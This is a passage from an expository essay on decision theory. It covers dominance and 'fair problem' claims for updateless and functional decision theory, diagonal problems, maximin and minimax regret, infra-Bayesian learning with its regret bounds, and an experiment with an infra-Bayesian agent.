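Adding φ nearly gives the agent the answer, since φ lists what each action leads to. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* weakens this requirement. The theory matches a rival on an extensional problem if it can prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. The post also reports that Fallenstein and a collaborator found a way to do without special axioms.

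The replacement is a sequence of statements about consistency. The first is that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove a contradiction, and the second is that Peano arithmetic doesn't prove that it proves one. In the notation of provability logic, with ⊥ for a contradiction, the sequence is ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on. All of these statements are true, each implies the ones before it, and Peano arithmetic can prove none of them. According to a theorem that the post credits to the logician George Boolos's work, any sentence built only from boxes, ⊥ and the ordinary logical connectives can be proved or disproved from a statement far enough along the sequence. φ is a true sentence of this kind, so it follows from some statement in the sequence.

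In the two-action example, B takes action 1 if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent or doesn't prove its own inconsistency. The first step, assuming only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, isn't enough for an agent to tell which action B takes. An agent that assumes Peano arithmetic doesn't prove its own inconsistency can tell that B takes action 1, and it wins by taking action 2.

The post adds that the result should also hold for another common version of the theory, which looks for a proof that it won't take some action and, if it finds one, takes that action.

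### Every problem has a winning version, but no version wins on every problem

Call the agent that assumes the nth statement on the ladder "version n". Fallenstein's result, in its improved form, is:

*For every extensional problem, there is a level N such that every version from N upwards is optimal on that problem.*

It is easy to misread this as:

*There is a level N such that version N is optimal on every extensional problem.*

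The second statement is false, because version N has its own evil problem, which is extensional. Higher versions do best on that problem, but they have evil problems too. So no single version does best on every extensional problem, even if each problem has some version that does best on it.

An agent has to start as some particular version, and the result doesn't give a level high enough for every problem it might face. If there are only finitely many problems, though, the two statements are equivalent, because each problem has its own level N and the highest of these levels works for them all. For example, someone who expects only extensional problems that can be written in at most a thousand symbols could in principle choose a single version that is never beaten on any of them. That version's evil problem takes more than a thousand symbols to write.

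### Claims of dominance on "fair" problems

Supporters of updateless theories have claimed dominance on less precisely defined classes. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, claims that causal and evidential agents, given the chance, would choose to imitate a timeless agent on "a large class of problems". Daniel Hintze's 2014 thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*, makes dominance on a class the main test of a theory. For Hintze, one procedure dominates another if it performs well wherever the other does and also on some problems where the other does badly. He argues that timeless decision theory dominates the causal and evidential theories, and that updateless decision theory dominates the timeless one.

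Hintze measures performance by expected payoff before the agent enters the problem. This decides Newcomb's problem in advance in favour of one-boxing.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can outperform all others in all settings. For example, a mind reader could give $1,000,000 to anyone who would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in that problem. They say functional decision theory appears superior to causal and evidential decision theory on these problems, and that they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair problem where it loses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported their research, announced the work in *New paper* (2017) without mentioning this limit. The announcement describes the theory as consistently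 outperforming both rivals and giving an account of "the full gamut of known decision problems".

In one example, functional decision theory does better than causal and evidential decision theory. A blackmailer has a secret that would cost both the blackmailer and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. The blackmailer can start a program that will publish the secret unless the agent pays $1,000, but starts it only after predicting that the agent would pay. Causal and evidential agents would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so they pay, and the blackmailer targets them. A functional agent would refuse, so the blackmailer leaves it alone. Refusing still costs less on average if the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay less than 0.1% of the time.

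Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a problem they find hard to classify as fair or unfair. Someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. A functional agent always loses this game, while other agents may win. This is an informal version of the evil problem. It meets their definition of a fair problem because the outcome depends only on what the agent does, but they consider it intuitively unfair. They suggest comparing the functional agent's result with a causal agent's result in a game against a copy of a causal agent, but say they don't know how to construct the matching game for such problems in general.

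In this case the conversion gives every agent a copy of itself. All predictable agents then lose, so the column no longer ranks the agents, and the effect is the same as deleting it. This at least treats the theories alike, since each theory's own diagonal problem disappears. It also suggests a rule that Yudkowsky and Soares don't state, that any model of an agent in a problem must be a model of whoever is playing. Newcomb's problem satisfies this rule because the predictor studies the person who will choose, but the original game against the copy does not.

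### Problems that contain other people

This rule would exclude a lot, because the world is full of agents who follow a particular theory regardless of who they meet. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a case called Procreation, in which an agent must decide whether to have a child, which would certainly make the agent's life miserable. The agent has reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended against having children, the agent would probably not exist, and the agent would rather be miserable than not exist. So a functional agent has the child and is miserable, while a causal agent with the same father doesn't have the child and has a better life.

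A reader objected that the case is contradictory if the father is certain to have decided as his child does. Schwarz replied that he meant a father who only probably decided the same way, and that he saw no statistical sense in which functional agents do better there. A defender could apply the rule and let the father follow the same theory as the child. Fathers who follow causal decision theory would then mostly have no children, so causal agents would mostly not exist, and functional agents would do better.

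*UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* gives another example, with strangers instead of relatives. Most of the population are timeless or updateless agents and a few are causal, but nobody knows who is who. The agents meet in random pairs to play the prisoner's dilemma once, and the causal agents do better.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of this game, two players who cooperate get $1,000,000 each, and two who defect get $1,000 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player nothing. Suppose 90% of the population is timeless and the other 10% is causal. The timeless agents cooperate, because their opponent is probably reasoning as they do, and they average $900,000. The causal agents defect and average $901,000. An entirely timeless population would average $1,000,000, and an entirely causal one $1,000. Sjölander's test, which gives everyone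 the same theory, therefore favors the timeless theory by $999,000, while a comparison within the mixed population favors the causal theory by $1,000.

This is hard to dismiss as unfair, because nobody can tell who follows which theory, so nobody can punish anyone for following one. Everyone also draws opponents from the same population.

### Does the class suit the winner?

Schwarz, who reviewed the paper on functional decision theory (FDT) for a philosophy journal, thinks the class of fair problems only looks neutral. The version he reviewed required the outcome to depend only on the agent's "actual and counterfactual" behaviour, and he asks what "depend" means. If it means that the behaviour is evidence about the outcome, evidential decision theory will often win. Functional theorists instead use *subjunctive dependence*, which links two physical systems that compute the same function,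 as two calculators do when they add the same numbers. A causal theorist might accept that notion but would say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the payoff also depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent doesn't control. Schwarz can see a reading on which functional agents do better in many "fair" problems, though not all, but he calls that reading "tailored to FDT".

Taken strictly, the causal theorist's complaint would also exclude the umbrella problem, since nobody controls the weather. A more reasonable version excludes only problems where something outside the agent's causal control still varies with the agent's choice, as the predictor's decision does. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that all three theories recommend the same actions on the remaining problems, so none does better than another on the class a causal theorist would accept as fair.

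The table compares three rules for which problems to include. It measures payoffs from before any prediction takes place.

| Rule for including a problem | Newcomb's problem | Game against a copy of a functional agent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing varies with the agent's choice unless the choice causes it | Excluded | Excluded | The three theories tie |
| The payoff depends only on the action taken | Included | Included | Every theory loses somewhere |
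| As above, but any model of an agent must be a model of the player | Included | Excluded | Functional theory has no known loss |

Only the third rule gives functional decision theory an advantage. The rule isn't arbitrary, since it excludes every theory's own diagonal problem. But someone who doesn't already accept functional decision theory has no obvious reason to care about performance on this particular class of problems.

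In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) calls it a weak argument to say that a theory does best on a class of problems if one can't define the class or explain why it is interesting. He also thinks the claim begs the question. Causal theorists hold that two-boxing has the higher expected payoff in Newcomb's problem, and evidential theorists hold that not smoking has the higher expected payoff in the smoking lesion problem, so each side can count the same cases as wins for its own theory.

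MacAskill also argues that functional decision theory does not compete with its rivals, because they answer different questions. The causal and evidential theories judge individual acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which theory would bring an agent the highest payoff over a lifetime, which is a question about procedures. In MacAskill's view, the best procedure for a human being would be a collection of rough rules that a brain can follow, rather than any of the three theories. Someone can consistently believe that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate in prisoner's dilemmas and that defecting is the right act when one comes up.

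Abram Demski, a researcher who replied under MacAskill's critique, accepts that the paper on functional decision theory should have defined fairness, but disputes that the arguments are symmetrical. Demski argues that causal and evidential agents would often, by their own standards, choose to implement functional decision theory for later problems, whereas a functional agent would choose its own theory. This supports functional decision theory without requiring a class of fair problems, although it still depends on which later problems the agent expects.

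A June 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, continued the argument with the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in functional decision theory. The reply was again that such cases are unfair and that the theory wins the fair ones.

### When does a problem begin?

Some of the disagreement comes from what people count as one problem. In MacAskill's Bomb case, an agent must take one of two open boxes. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it, which will burn the agent to death if they take that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there after predicting that the agent would take the right box, and left a note saying so. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory recommends the left box, because an agent who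 takes it will almost never find a bomb there. He thinks a theory must never recommend an act when the agent knows for certain that another act would turn out better.

Taking the left box is a terrible choice if the problem begins when the agent sees the bomb. But if it begins before the prediction, people who would take the left box whether or not they saw the bomb pay nothing and burn to death once in a trillion trillion cases, while people who would take the right box always lose $100. The left-box group does better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

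Schwarz makes a similar point about blackmail. An agent who already has the letter and could end the matter by paying $1 does better by paying. He thinks the better test is how well a theory does across many problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, and that by this test selfish causal agents generally do better than selfish functional ones. He admits he can't prove that this test is better.

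Demski holds that every decision problem should come with a definite way of getting agents into it, which he calls its construction, and that we should judge agents by how they do in the whole construction. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a good bet after losing it. Another commenter noted that MacAskill doesn't specify what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw an empty left box, it took that box, so a real agent who sees a bomb there knows that the predictor has made its rare mistake. In that case, even an updateless agent takes the right box.

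Demski also describes a class of problems on which the claim of optimality holds exactly, namely single-player games drawn as trees of chance events and choices. In each game, updateless decision theory picks the plan with the highest expected payoff calculated from the start of the tree, so no other procedure beats it on this class by that measure. MacAskill objects that judging by the starting probabilities can't be right. He argues that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches, but has since tasted both kinds and prefers hummus, should choose hummus. Demski answers that the plan "choose whichever I turn out to like" has the highest expected payoff from the start, and that this plan also leads to hummus.

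Diagonal problems do not stop a procedure from doing as well as possible here, because a tree has to show who makes each decision. When a follower of X plays Skalse's problem, the same procedure determines both what goes in the boxes and what the follower chooses, so the tree must represent the two as a single decision. When a follower of Y plays, the contents of the boxes are fixed whatever the follower chooses. The two players therefore get different trees, and each player can do as well as possible in their own tree. In this class, the diagonal problem counts as two problems, as a defender of X wanted to say.

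*Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"*, a post from July 2026, concludes that the debate has reached an impasse. Its proposed way out starts from the common observation that the theories popular on LessWrong have a different purpose from academic ones. If they are theories of which commitments to make, the two sides enter different values in the same cell of the table. For a functional agent in the Bomb case, one side enters almost no loss and the other enters death.

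## When does a worst-case guarantee say anything?

Dominance gives no ranking on a large problem class, because each procedure beats any given rival on some problem. Maximin ignores such comparisons and looks only at each procedure's worst case. If V(π, e) is the payoff of procedure π in problem e, and E is the problem class, maximin picks the π that achieves

max over π of (min over e in E of V(π, e)).

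The inner minimum is the procedure's guarantee. As long as the actual problem belongs to E, the procedure gets at least this much.

A worst-case guarantee can be worthless if one problem in the class pays the same low amount whatever anyone does. Suppose payoffs can't fall below 0 and one problem always pays 0. Then every procedure has a lowest payoff of 0, so maximin ranks them all equally, including one that gets less than it could in every other problem. The class of all computable environments, which Leike and Hutter used, contains such a problem, because a very short program can return a reward of 0 every time. The problem doesn't affect dominance, because all procedures tie in it.

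Removing the all-zero problem doesn't help much. Suppose the class contains 2ⁿ locks, one for each sequence of n presses on a left and a right button. Each lock allows one attempt and gives a reward of 1 for its own sequence and 0 for any other. An agent's probabilities of entering the sequences add up to 1, so it enters at least one of them with probability 1/2ⁿ or less. With ten presses, no procedure can guarantee an expected reward above 1/1,024. If the class contains locks of every length, no procedure can guarantee anything above 0, even though every lock can be opened.

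Maximin also behaves badly when the agent's choice makes a small difference to the payoff in a terrible problem. Suppose one crop earns a farmer 100 in a normal year and 1 if a volcano erupts, and another earns 50 in a normal year and 2 after an eruption. Maximin picks the second crop, however rare eruptions are. A useful guarantee therefore requires restricting the class of problems.

### Worst case over a set of distributions

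One restriction is to choose a set of probability distributions over the problems, leaving out the unreasonable ones. The agent then picks the procedure whose lowest expected payoff over the set is highest. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler studied this rule in a 1989 paper. If the set contains a single distribution, the agent simply maximizes expected payoff. If it contains every distribution, the rule is plain maximin, because for each procedure some distribution puts all its weight on that procedure's worst problem.

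Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, of which between 30 and 60 are red and the rest are black. A person wins $100 by guessing the colour of the next ball. Guessing red has an expected value of at least $30, and guessing black at least $40. Tossing a coin to choose the colour has an expected value of $50 whatever the urn holds, so the worst-case rule favours the coin. For a person with a single distribution, the coin is never better than the best guess. If they expect 45 red balls, for example, guessing black is worth $55.

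If the urn could hold any mixture, guessing one colour would guarantee nothing, but the coin would still guarantee $50. So how informative a guarantee is depends on which possibilities the set excludes and on whether the agent can hedge.

### The option to walk away

One can also consider only problems in which the agent can decline and keep what it has. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) constructed a problem of this kind where a causal agent chooses an option that loses money.

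A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no source of randomness that the seller can't predict.

The box the buyer takes contains $3 only if the prediction was wrong. On average it is worth $0.75, so the buyer loses $0.25. An evidential agent therefore declines.

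A causal agent treats the contents of the boxes as settled. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be its probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, box 1 and box 2. Then box 1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one is 1/2 or more. A box that is at least 50% likely to contain $3 is worth at least $1.50, so the agent buys one and expects to make $0.50 or more. Once it has chosen, it realises that the box is probably empty and regrets the purchase.

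Even if the seller's predictions are right only 55% of the time, she profits by putting any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes.

Causal theorists dispute what "expected loss" means here, so Oesterheld and Conitzer added a version in which the loss is certain. On Monday, the seller offers not to show the buyer the boxes on Tuesday, for a $0.20 fee. A causal agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 by it, so it pays the fee, even though it could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

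Oesterheld and Conitzer require only that an agent should not lose money when it could have walked away without loss. They call it unrealistic to require the highest possible payoff in every problem, because a problem can reward agents for using a rival theory.

Diagonal problems don't defeat this standard. In Skalse's problem, a follower of a theory that requires the transparent box earns less than its rival but still gets $1,000. A problem could make a given theory's followers lose money whatever they choose, but only by penalising those who decline, so it would have no free exit and fall outside the class. The standard is weak, though, because an agent that declines every offer meets it without ever earning anything. The standard can disqualify a theory, but it doesn't rank the theories that pass.

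It also matters who gains from a problem. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's problem will hardly ever come up, because nobody makes money by offering it. The seller of the boxes does make money, so she has a reason to look for causal agents.

A causal theorist might reply that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that if the buyer is a deterministic computer program, a seller who has its code can predict it perfectly. As evidence that people are fairly predictable too, they cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors.

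Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider repairing causal decision theory with a set of distributions. Suppose box 1 is probably empty under one distribution in the set, and box 2 is probably empty under another. Each purchase then loses money under its worst distribution, so an agent that judges options by their worst distribution declines to buy. The same agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both brings $1,000 more than taking one under every distribution. They conclude that causal decision theory needs a substantial change, either of this kind or one that gives up two-boxing.

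### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

A learning agent needs more than a fixed set of distributions, because it has to revise its beliefs as observations come in. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a framework for doing this. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, presented it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

The framework addresses a weakness of ordinary Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives a probability to everything the agent might observe. The standard guarantees assume that the truth is on the list. The truth can't be on the list if the world is more complex than the agent or contains the agent itself.

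Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. An agent believes a coin has a fixed but unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. In fact, the coin gives one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After the eight tails, the agent has seen ten tails in fifteen tosses and gives the next tail a probability of 11/17, or about 65%. The next sixteen tosses are all heads. The agent then thinks heads more likely, but the next thirty-two tosses are all tails.

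In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of distributions. It can say that every second toss is fair and nothing at all about the others. Within a hypothesis, the agent judges a policy by its lowest expected payoff. Across hypotheses, it takes an average weighted by a prior. If mᵢ(π) is the lowest expected payoff of policy π under hypothesis i, and wᵢ is the weight of that hypothesis, then the policy's score is

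w₁m₁(π) + w₂m₂(π) + w₃m₃(π) + …

Weighting the hypotheses separately deals with the all-zero problem. Suppose the agent gives 5% weight to the hypothesis that everything pays 0, and 95% to one that guarantees 0.4 for the left button and 0.3 for the right. The left button scores 0.38 and the right 0.285, so the all-zero hypothesis lowers both scores without changing the choice. If the agent put all the distributions into a single set instead, both buttons would score 0.

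Gelb also describes a betting game much like the sale of the boxes. There are two yes-or-no questions, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. An opponent who knows the answers and can predict the bettor chooses which question to ask. A correct bet wins $1.10, a wrong one loses $1, and the bettor may refuse to bet.

A Bayesian who assumes that their own bet has no influence on the right answer values a bet at $0.05 and accepts. But they would be right about both questions only a quarter of the time. The rest of the time, the opponent can ask a question they get wrong. Over all rounds, they lose an average of $0.475 per round. An infra-Bayesian's set of distributions includes some with an opponent like this one, so every bet has a negative worst case and the agent refuses to bet.

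### Updating without forgetting the other branch

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to revise one distribution. Applying it separately to each distribution in a set can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. The 2020 introduction shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments and has no probabilities for them:

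- In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 after tails, whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

Before the toss, the best policy that doesn't randomise is to say "tails" every time. It averages 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up averages 1 and 0.25, with a worst case of 0.25.

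Now the coin lands heads. If the agent ignores what would have happened after tails, it sees two environments. One pays 1 for saying "heads", and the other pays 1 for saying "tails". Either answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan. The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this by adding to each environment's payoff what the agent would have earned after tails, multiplied by the chance of tails. By saying "tails" after tails, the agent would have earned 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second.

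| After heads, the agent says | First environment | Second environment | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it had planned.

To keep track of this, the agent stores each distribution μ with a scale λ and an offset b. The value of a payoff function f is then λ times its expected value under μ, plus b. After an observation, the agent does three things:

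1. It keeps only the part of λμ that agrees with the observation, without scaling each distribution back up to 1. A distribution that gave the observation a 1% chance therefore counts for much less than one that gave it 50%.
2. It adds to b the expected payoff from the branches that the observation has ruled out.
3. It rescales the whole set at once, so that a constant payoff of 0 is worth 0 and a constant payoff of 1 is worth 1.

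If the set contains only one distribution, this is the same as Bayes' rule.

The agent can't update its beliefs without knowing what it wants, because the update depends on its payoffs in branches that didn't happen. Someone who thinks those branches no longer matter once the coin has landed will reject the rule, for much the same reason that MacAskill refuses to take the box with the bomb.

Economists and philosophers had used sets of probabilities long before 2020. In the AXRP podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said infra-Bayesianism added a new mathematical language, something about the update rule, a link to reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to problems like Newcomb's.

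### Newcomb's problem and "Nirvana"

Plain maximin takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. But one-boxing yields $0 only if the predictor wrongly expected two-boxing. To represent an accurate predictor, Kosoy and Appel use the Nirvana trick. The set of environments contains one for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent does something the predictor didn't expect, it gets an infinite reward, called Nirvana.

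| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | Infinite |
| Agent two-boxes | Infinite | $1,000 |

The agent judges each option by the lowest entry in its row, so it ignores the cases in which the predictor errs, because their reward is infinite. One-boxing guarantees $1,000,000 and two-boxing guarantees $1,000, so the agent one-boxes.

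This is enough for the standard problem but not for the transparent version with a perfect predictor. Suppose the agent would take only the second box on seeing the million, but the predictor expects it to take both. The second box is then empty, so the agent never sees a million, never contradicts the prediction and gets no infinite reward. The worst-case calculation therefore still includes this case, and the policy that would earn the million guarantees no more than $1,000, which the agent could also guarantee by always taking both boxes.

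The guarantee holds again if the predictor has a small chance of filling the box by mistake. Every situation then has some chance of occurring, so a wrong prediction risks being contradicted. If a contradiction carries infinite reward, even a tiny risk of one rules out the bad case.

The general condition is *pseudocausality*, which requires that the environment not depend on what the agent would do in situations that have no chance of arising. Under this condition, a theorem at the end of Gelb's series *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* relates optimal behaviour in the infra-Bayesian model to optimal behaviour in the original problem. Pseudocausality restricts the problem class, as the definitions of "fair" problems do, but it is stated precisely and doesn't mention any decision theory.

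### What an agent can learn against an adversary

Worst-case reasoning is of little use to a learning agent unless the agent can find out which guarantees hold. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) determines when an agent can do this.

In this setting, an agent acts for T rounds and receives a reward between 0 and 1 in each. A *model* gives, for each action, a convex set of distributions over what the agent might observe, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. The environment can use any distribution in the set and can change it from round to round in response to the agent's earlier actions. A model's *maximin value* is the highest average reward that a single action guarantees. The agent's regret is T times this value minus its expected total reward in the worst environment that fits the model.

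Several models can be true of an environment at once. One may imply that an action's reward is at least 0.2, and another that it is at least 0.7. An agent with low regret on every model does about as well as the highest guarantee from any true model. A model that allows anything has a maximin value of 0, so any agent meets its guarantee, and including it doesn't weaken the guarantees from the others.

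A class of models is *learnable* if some algorithm's regret grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1, whichever model is true. The regret per round then shrinks towards 0. Whether this is possible depends on a quantity called the decision-estimation coefficient. Roughly, it measures how much reward the agent may have to give up per round while its actions reveal too little to tell the models apart. Appel and Kosoy prove that their algorithm's regret is at most

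2T·dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here dec(ε) is the coefficient at precision ε = √(β/T), where β limits the total error of the agent's forecasts. The parameter α limits the total amount by which those forecasts can overestimate the agent's reward, and δ is the chance that the forecasts fail.

If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the agent can make good enough forecasts, the class is learnable. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every such power, no algorithm can learn the class. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, when the coefficient shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound grows like T^(3/4) and the lower bound like T^(1/2), ignoring the effect of forecasting error.

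For a finite class of models, the forecasts come from a simulated betting market. Each model has a bettor who profits when the model is true and the market's forecasts keep departing from it. Another bettor profits when the forecasts are too optimistic about the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning forever, which limits the forecasts' total error.

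Appel and Kosoy apply this to repeated tasks with finitely many states, where the agent knows only a set of possible distributions for what each action leads to. Their bound on regret over T repetitions grows like √T, while the best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3). For a million repetitions, ignoring the other factors, their bound is 1,000 instead of 10,000.

These results assume that some model in the class is true. This is much weaker than assuming an exact description of the world, because a model can leave unspecified everything the agent doesn't understand. The main practical drawback is that the algorithm is not computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve regret that grows like √T in the repeated tasks.

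### The first working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an infra-Bayesian agent and tested it on small problems, mostly "bandits", in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two arms that give a reward of 1 or 0 with some probability. In four ordinary bandits, they checked the agent by giving it a single distribution instead of a set of distributions. Its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent.

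In another bandit, the first arm's chance of paying lay between 0.3 and 0.7 and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The chances could change at every step, so the agent could not predict them from past rewards. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret relative to the better arm is at most 0.3 per pull, compared with 0.5 for an agent that always pulls the first arm.

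We can't conclude much from this comparison about Bayesian agents in general, because Aryal and colleagues chose agents that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances. They note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

They also tested Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one. With a predictor of accuracy α, one-boxing earns 10α on average and two-boxing earns 11 − 10α, so one-boxing is better above 55% accuracy. The agent chose the better option at every accuracy tested. But it already knew the payoffs and the accuracy, which left no unknowns for worst-case reasoning to handle. It one-boxed above 55% because it evaluated whole policies and its model made the prediction depend on the policy, as an updateless agent's model would.

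The most informative experiment was a bandit in which one arm gave a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, the arm with the higher chance of reward also had a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was more likely to give a reward, but assigned no probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents it was compared with did assign one, sometimes a badly wrong one. Some were greedy and always took the action that looked best, while others used Thompson sampling, which draws a hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true.

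| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Its prior for "risky" | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.60 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 7.5% | 28.80 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 609.60 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595.20 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.60 |
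| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.40 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.5% | 1.60 |

When the world was usually risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a greedy Bayesian with the right prior and far better than Bayesians with the wrong one. When the world was usually safe, it had about a hundred times the regret of the greedy Bayesian. Each pull of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to the regret, so a regret of 39.60 is equivalent to 99 such pulls.

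If we treat the medians as typical, the infra-Bayesian agent has lower average regret than a greedy Bayesian with a 1% prior when the true chance of a risky world is above about 6%. So choosing between them still requires a rough idea of how common risky worlds are.

The implementation handles only problems with few possible outcomes and no changing state, so actions don't affect what the agent can do later. Aryal and colleagues leave continuous states, large sets of hypotheses and plans of several steps to future work. They also say that their agent's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In the bandit with changing chances, for example, it could earn 0.3 less per pull than the better arm forever. It would still have no regret by Appel and Kosoy's measure, because it always gets at least the 0.4 that the model guarantees.

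### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Savage's complaint about ignored evidence applies to the bandit with changing chances. Even if the first arm paid more than the second for a million rounds, the agent would keep pulling the second. Aryal and colleagues consider this correct, because an adversary might be making the first arm look attractive to lower its payoff as soon as the agent switches.

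The developers of infra-Bayesianism reply that their agents assume the worst only about what they can't learn. The agent in that bandit had a single hypothesis, under which the past was no guide to the future. Suppose it also gives some weight to the hypothesis that each arm's chance of a payoff is fixed. It can then try the first arm now and then, switch to it if its payoffs are higher, and switch back if they drop. Over a long run, the agent loses little by doing this if the arms really are unpredictable and gains a lot if they aren't.

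The same reply applies to remote disasters. A person might have a stroke in the next minute, and if they followed plain maximin they would plan for it. An infra-Bayesian agent can have a hypothesis that puts a low upper limit on the chance of a stroke, and can learn from experience that this hypothesis fits.

This answers the objection that such an agent always expects the worst, but it requires someone to supply the hypotheses and their weights. The weights can determine the result over a hundred pulls, but they matter less over a long run because Appel and Kosoy's bound holds for every model in a learnable class.

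The reply also doesn't cover facts that are dangerous to learn. In the experiment with risky worlds, the agent could find out that the higher-reward arm was safe only by pulling it many times, and each pull might have lost it 1,000. It mostly kept to the lower-reward arm, even though 99% of the worlds were safe.

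## How does minimax regret rank procedures, and what are the objections?

Savage's regret deals with a weakness of maximin, which lets one problem in which everybody earns little settle the whole ranking. If P is the list of procedures under comparison and V(π, e) is again the payoff of procedure π in problem e, the *regret* of π in e is

R(π, e) = (max over ρ in P of V(ρ, e)) − V(π, e).

The first term is the benchmark, the best payoff that any procedure on the list gets in that problem. Minimax regret picks the π that achieves

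min over π in P of (max over e in E of R(π, e)).

If no procedure can do well on a problem, every procedure has a regret of 0 on it, so the problem doesn't affect the choice. Similarly, the possible volcanic eruption has almost no effect on the farmer's choice. The crop that earns more in a normal year has a regret of 0 in a normal year and 1 after an eruption, while the other crop has a regret of 50 in a normal year and 0 after an eruption. Minimax regret therefore picks the first crop, whereas maximin picks the second.

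A practical reason for planners to prefer regret is that it subtracts out costs their decisions don't affect. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, describe an electricity planner who must decide how much generating capacity to build without knowing how many homes will switch to hydrogen heating. The planner's decision doesn't affect the high cost of hydrogen infrastructure, but that cost can make the hydrogen scenario the most expensive one. A planner who minimises the worst cost would then plan for that scenario alone.

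Anderson and Zachary also compared the two rules on random tables with two equally likely scenarios and three options, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost gave an average cost of 0.343, and minimax regret gave 0.329. The lowest average that any rule could achieve is 0.325.

Savage's complaint that maximin can ignore evidence applies to medical trials. Suppose a hospital's old treatment cures half its patients, and the hospital tests a new one whose cure rate could be anything. Always using the old treatment guarantees a 50% cure rate. Any rule that sometimes switches after good results averages less than 50% if the new treatment is worse, because chance results will sometimes favour it. So under maximin the hospital never switches, however well the new treatment does in the trial. Minimax regret also counts what patients lose if the hospital keeps the old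 treatment and the new one is better. Manski reports that when a trial compares two treatments in groups of equal size, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever cured more people.

### A rival that nobody adopts

Suppose there are two problems. Procedure A scores 0 in problem 1 and 10 in problem 2, procedure B scores 6 and 5, and procedure C scores −10 and 20. The table shows the regrets with and without C on the list.

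| Procedure | Payoffs | Regrets, list A and B | Largest | Regrets, list A, B and C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
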